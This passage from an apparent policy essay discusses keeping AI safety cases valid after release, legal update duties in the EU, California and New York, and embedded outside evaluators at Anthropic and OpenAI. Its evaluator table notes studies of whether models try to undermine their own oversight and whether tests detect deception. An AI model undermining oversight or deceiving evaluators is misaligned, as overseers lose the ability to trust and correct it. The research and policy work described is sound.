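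Each gap makes the others worse. Unless someone has written down which tools the claim covers, nobody can tell whether adding a tool should trigger a review. The reviewers warn that without a way to maintain it, even a good safety case "degrades silently as the system and its environment evolve".

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise most research on AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished model is safe to release. In industries such as aerospace, engineers begin a safety case during development and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues accept that the AI research mentions monitoring after release, but argue that it gives little detail on how to do it. They also object to its neglect of earlier choices about design and training. The problem extends beyond safety cases. The long review of open problems in AI risk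 management by Ziosi and colleagues left out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

### Does fast replacement make maintenance unnecessary?

Google DeepMind's safety case may have been research, published to show what such an argument could look like. If so, it didn't need a maintenance plan. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the company had used it to decide on a release, and the company's framework describes its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, so a reader could easily take it as part of the reason for releasing the model. A sentence stating the purpose of the safety case would have prevented this confusion.

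A more general defence is that frontier models are soon replaced. If a developer releases a new best model every few months and assesses each one afresh, it might do better to spend its effort on the next assessment than on updating the last one.

That works only if the old model goes out of service. Suppose a safety case is valid for four months and a deployer keeps using the model for 18 months. Unless someone renews the case, the model runs for 14 months without a valid one. A model with open weights can stay in use for much longer.

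If an assessment finds that a more capable successor can't carry out an attack with the latest tools, the older model probably can't either. If the successor can, the assessment doesn't show whether the older model can too. The inference also doesn't extend to safeguards, because the older model may still be running with weaker filters.

Developers can also take longer to replace their models. While Anthropic's pause lasts, its existing models will remain the most advanced ones it offers to the public, and their assessments will have to stay valid for longer than anyone planned. When a new model does arrive, the conclusion that the old one was safe does not always hold for it. The safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are deliberately improving some of them, since a model that understands its own situation is also a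 more useful assistant.

A developer that replaces its models quickly has good reason to do less updating of each safety assessment, but not to stop updating it. For a model with three months left in service, the developer might re-run only the attacks that have improved most since launch. It needs to know how many people still use each version, and should keep assessing a version until it withdraws that version.

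### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

Developers of the most capable models now have some legal duties after release. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

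Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The report has to describe the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Google DeepMind's safety case lacked such a description. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if new tools change what the model can do, or if a serious incident casts doubt on the conclusion. It must also monitor the model after release and give outside evaluators free access for that purpose.

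The developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, but it can skip this update for a model that has not changed. If the world changes around an unchanged model, an update therefore depends on the developer noticing one of the other triggers.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. The developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

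New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Regular updates | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Model report every six months for the most capable models, unless unchanged | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Framework reviewed every year | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
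| New York, RAISE Act | Framework reviewed every year | 72 hours |

Neither state law sets a date for re-testing a model that hasn't changed. The incident rules apply to older models, but they help only after something has gone wrong. If a model gradually becomes less safe, for example because better attack software is slowly spreading, there might be no reportable incident until an attack succeeds.

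### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Until then, most outsiders had tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss a lot because many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment. Anthropic's missing filters are an example, since nobody could have discovered their absence by testing the model alone. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it gains from wider access, but the argument is sound.

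Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

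OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge but welcomed the project and the choice of assessors.

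Two of the assessors have described their own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the sources for the last two columns here:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | On site, within an agreed scope |
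| Length | No end date announced | Four months, six people | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own oversight during training, evaluation and internal use | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work | A public report on the quality of the tests |

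These rights clearly improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from inside Anthropic, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the public evidence is thin, but they must trust METR's judgement of the rest.

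Released models get less attention. Apollo Research and Transluce are studying training, internal tests and internal use, all of which matter most before release. METR can also examine released models, because it reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect its comments. An outside review can therefore lead to changes in an assessment months after publication.

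After a six-week visit, evaluators have to come back and run the same tests again to find out whether a safeguard still works in a model's second year. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A developer could give its evaluators a list of every version still in service, with the conditions attached to each safety conclusion, and let them choose one version at random every three months. They would test it with the newest public tools and use each route into the model to send a request that the filters should block. This might take a few days for an older version, and the evaluators wouldn't have to wait for the developer to decide that something had changed.
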